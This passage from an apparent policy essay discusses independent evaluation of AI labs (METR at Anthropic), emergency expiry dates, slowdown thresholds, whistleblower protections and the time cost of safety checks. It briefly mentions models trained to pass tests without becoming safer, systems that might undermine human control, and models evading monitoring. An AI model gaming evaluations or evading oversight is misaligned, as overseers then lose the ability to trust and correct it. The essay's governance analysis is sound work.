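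The October review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team the kind of access its employees have. Сизов's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto but can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand.

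Giving evaluators deep access does not always mean that outsiders learn more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean that a government analyst who reads the public version must take METR's judgement largely on trust.

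Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom governments place in large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. The last point is the most serious, since bank supervisors work for the state and can give orders. Even so, the Federal Reserve admitted in 2023 that its supervisors had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made the bank fix them in time.

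Independent assessment would not solve everything, because the science is immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies may have trained their models to do well on existing tests without making them safer. She worries that it is premature to talk of auditors verifying safety when companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could disprove. Governments could help by requiring such claims, even before anyone knows how to verify them all.

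### Limits on the emergency itself

The designs so far try to get the hazard counted. Another approach limits how long a threat framing can keep it off the agenda. If an emergency measure has an expiry date, officials have to renew it to keep it in force and, ideally, defend it with fresh evidence.

American experience with expiry dates is mixed. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later because presidents kept renewing it. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version, in which the legislature must renew emergency powers every two months, by majorities that rise from 60% to 70% and then 80%. A small minority could then end an emergency that was being renewed out of habit, but it could also end one that was still justified.

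Expiry worked better in 2015, when the law behind the secret collection of Americans' phone records lapsed. Congress restored it a day later but banned bulk collection in the same act. The deadline forced a vote, though legislators knew what they were voting on largely because Edward Snowden had leaked documents two years earlier. If a waiver of AI safety tests expired, a vote on renewing it would be a weak check unless someone had reported what went wrong while it was in force.

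Stating beforehand what would justify slowing down lets people choose a threshold calmly, rather than in a crisis with a rival's latest model in front of them. Respondents to the 2026 survey wrote that no such threshold exists for loss of control. Companies have made their own commitments of this kind, but these have weakened. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

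A promise that its author can rewrite is weak in the situation it is meant for. However, Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their trial-and-error training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Visible accidents prompted the slowdown, and might have done so whatever the companies' written policies required. A government threshold would be more useful for dangers with less obvious warning signs, and it would be more binding if Congress wrote it into law.

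Thresholds also need people who report when a system has crossed one. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email criticizing managers for not seeking photographs of the damaged wing, but never sent it to them because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Under the 1974 law on nuclear regulation, directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies must tell the regulator about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and they face civil penalties if they knowingly fail to do so, according to ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. In 1978, Congress also protected nuclear workers from retaliation for reporting hazards.

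Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The system collects reports of hazards that cause no accident and that no inspector would otherwise hear about.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. A researcher on a classified federal project would have a harder time reporting such a danger, because the people entitled to hear the concern might be the people running the project. The project would need at least one cleared recipient outside the program, with authority to take the matter to Congress. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on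 AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) says that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done.

### The cost in time

Advocates of racing object that a rival may use the time these checks take. Each check may look minor when officials consider it alone, but four offices that each take a month, one after another, use up four months of a six-month lead. A competitor that does no tests loses no time. Commenting on the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz. If that is right, too many checks could hand control of the technology to a government that cares less about safety.

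Some of the designs cause delay. An independent authority can refuse a waiver, and the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. But most only produce information. A net assessment, a premortem or a confidential report need not stop engineers from working, so for these *m* is close to zero, as it was for the Los Alamos calculation about the atmosphere. Offices can also work at the same time, so four one-month tests that begin together take one month if the testers have enough staff and computing power.

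Accidents also cause delays. After the *Columbia* accident, the shuttles did not fly for about 30 months. A one-month check would therefore have saved time on average if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to AI accidents that a developer survives, since those of summer 2026 led companies to slow their training. It does not apply to a catastrophe that permanently ends the program, because the other damage would matter more than the lost time.

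The objection applies most strongly to publication. An honest page about American weaknesses would interest the Chinese government, and a description of how models evade monitoring could help someone who wanted to misuse them. Classifying the page would reduce this danger, but fewer people would be able to find mistakes in it. A workable compromise would be to publish the overall estimate and its basis, and give the details to cleared reviewers who did not help write it.

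Publication could also make delay less of a disadvantage by encouraging the rival to slow down too, since a rival has little reason to believe a private promise. If Washington published the conditions under which it would slow down, Chinese officials could at least judge whether it kept to them, and could offer conditions of their own through the two governments' new channel for AI incidents. Either side's conduct would be difficult to verify, because most of the evidence is inside laboratories that neither government wants the other to inspect.
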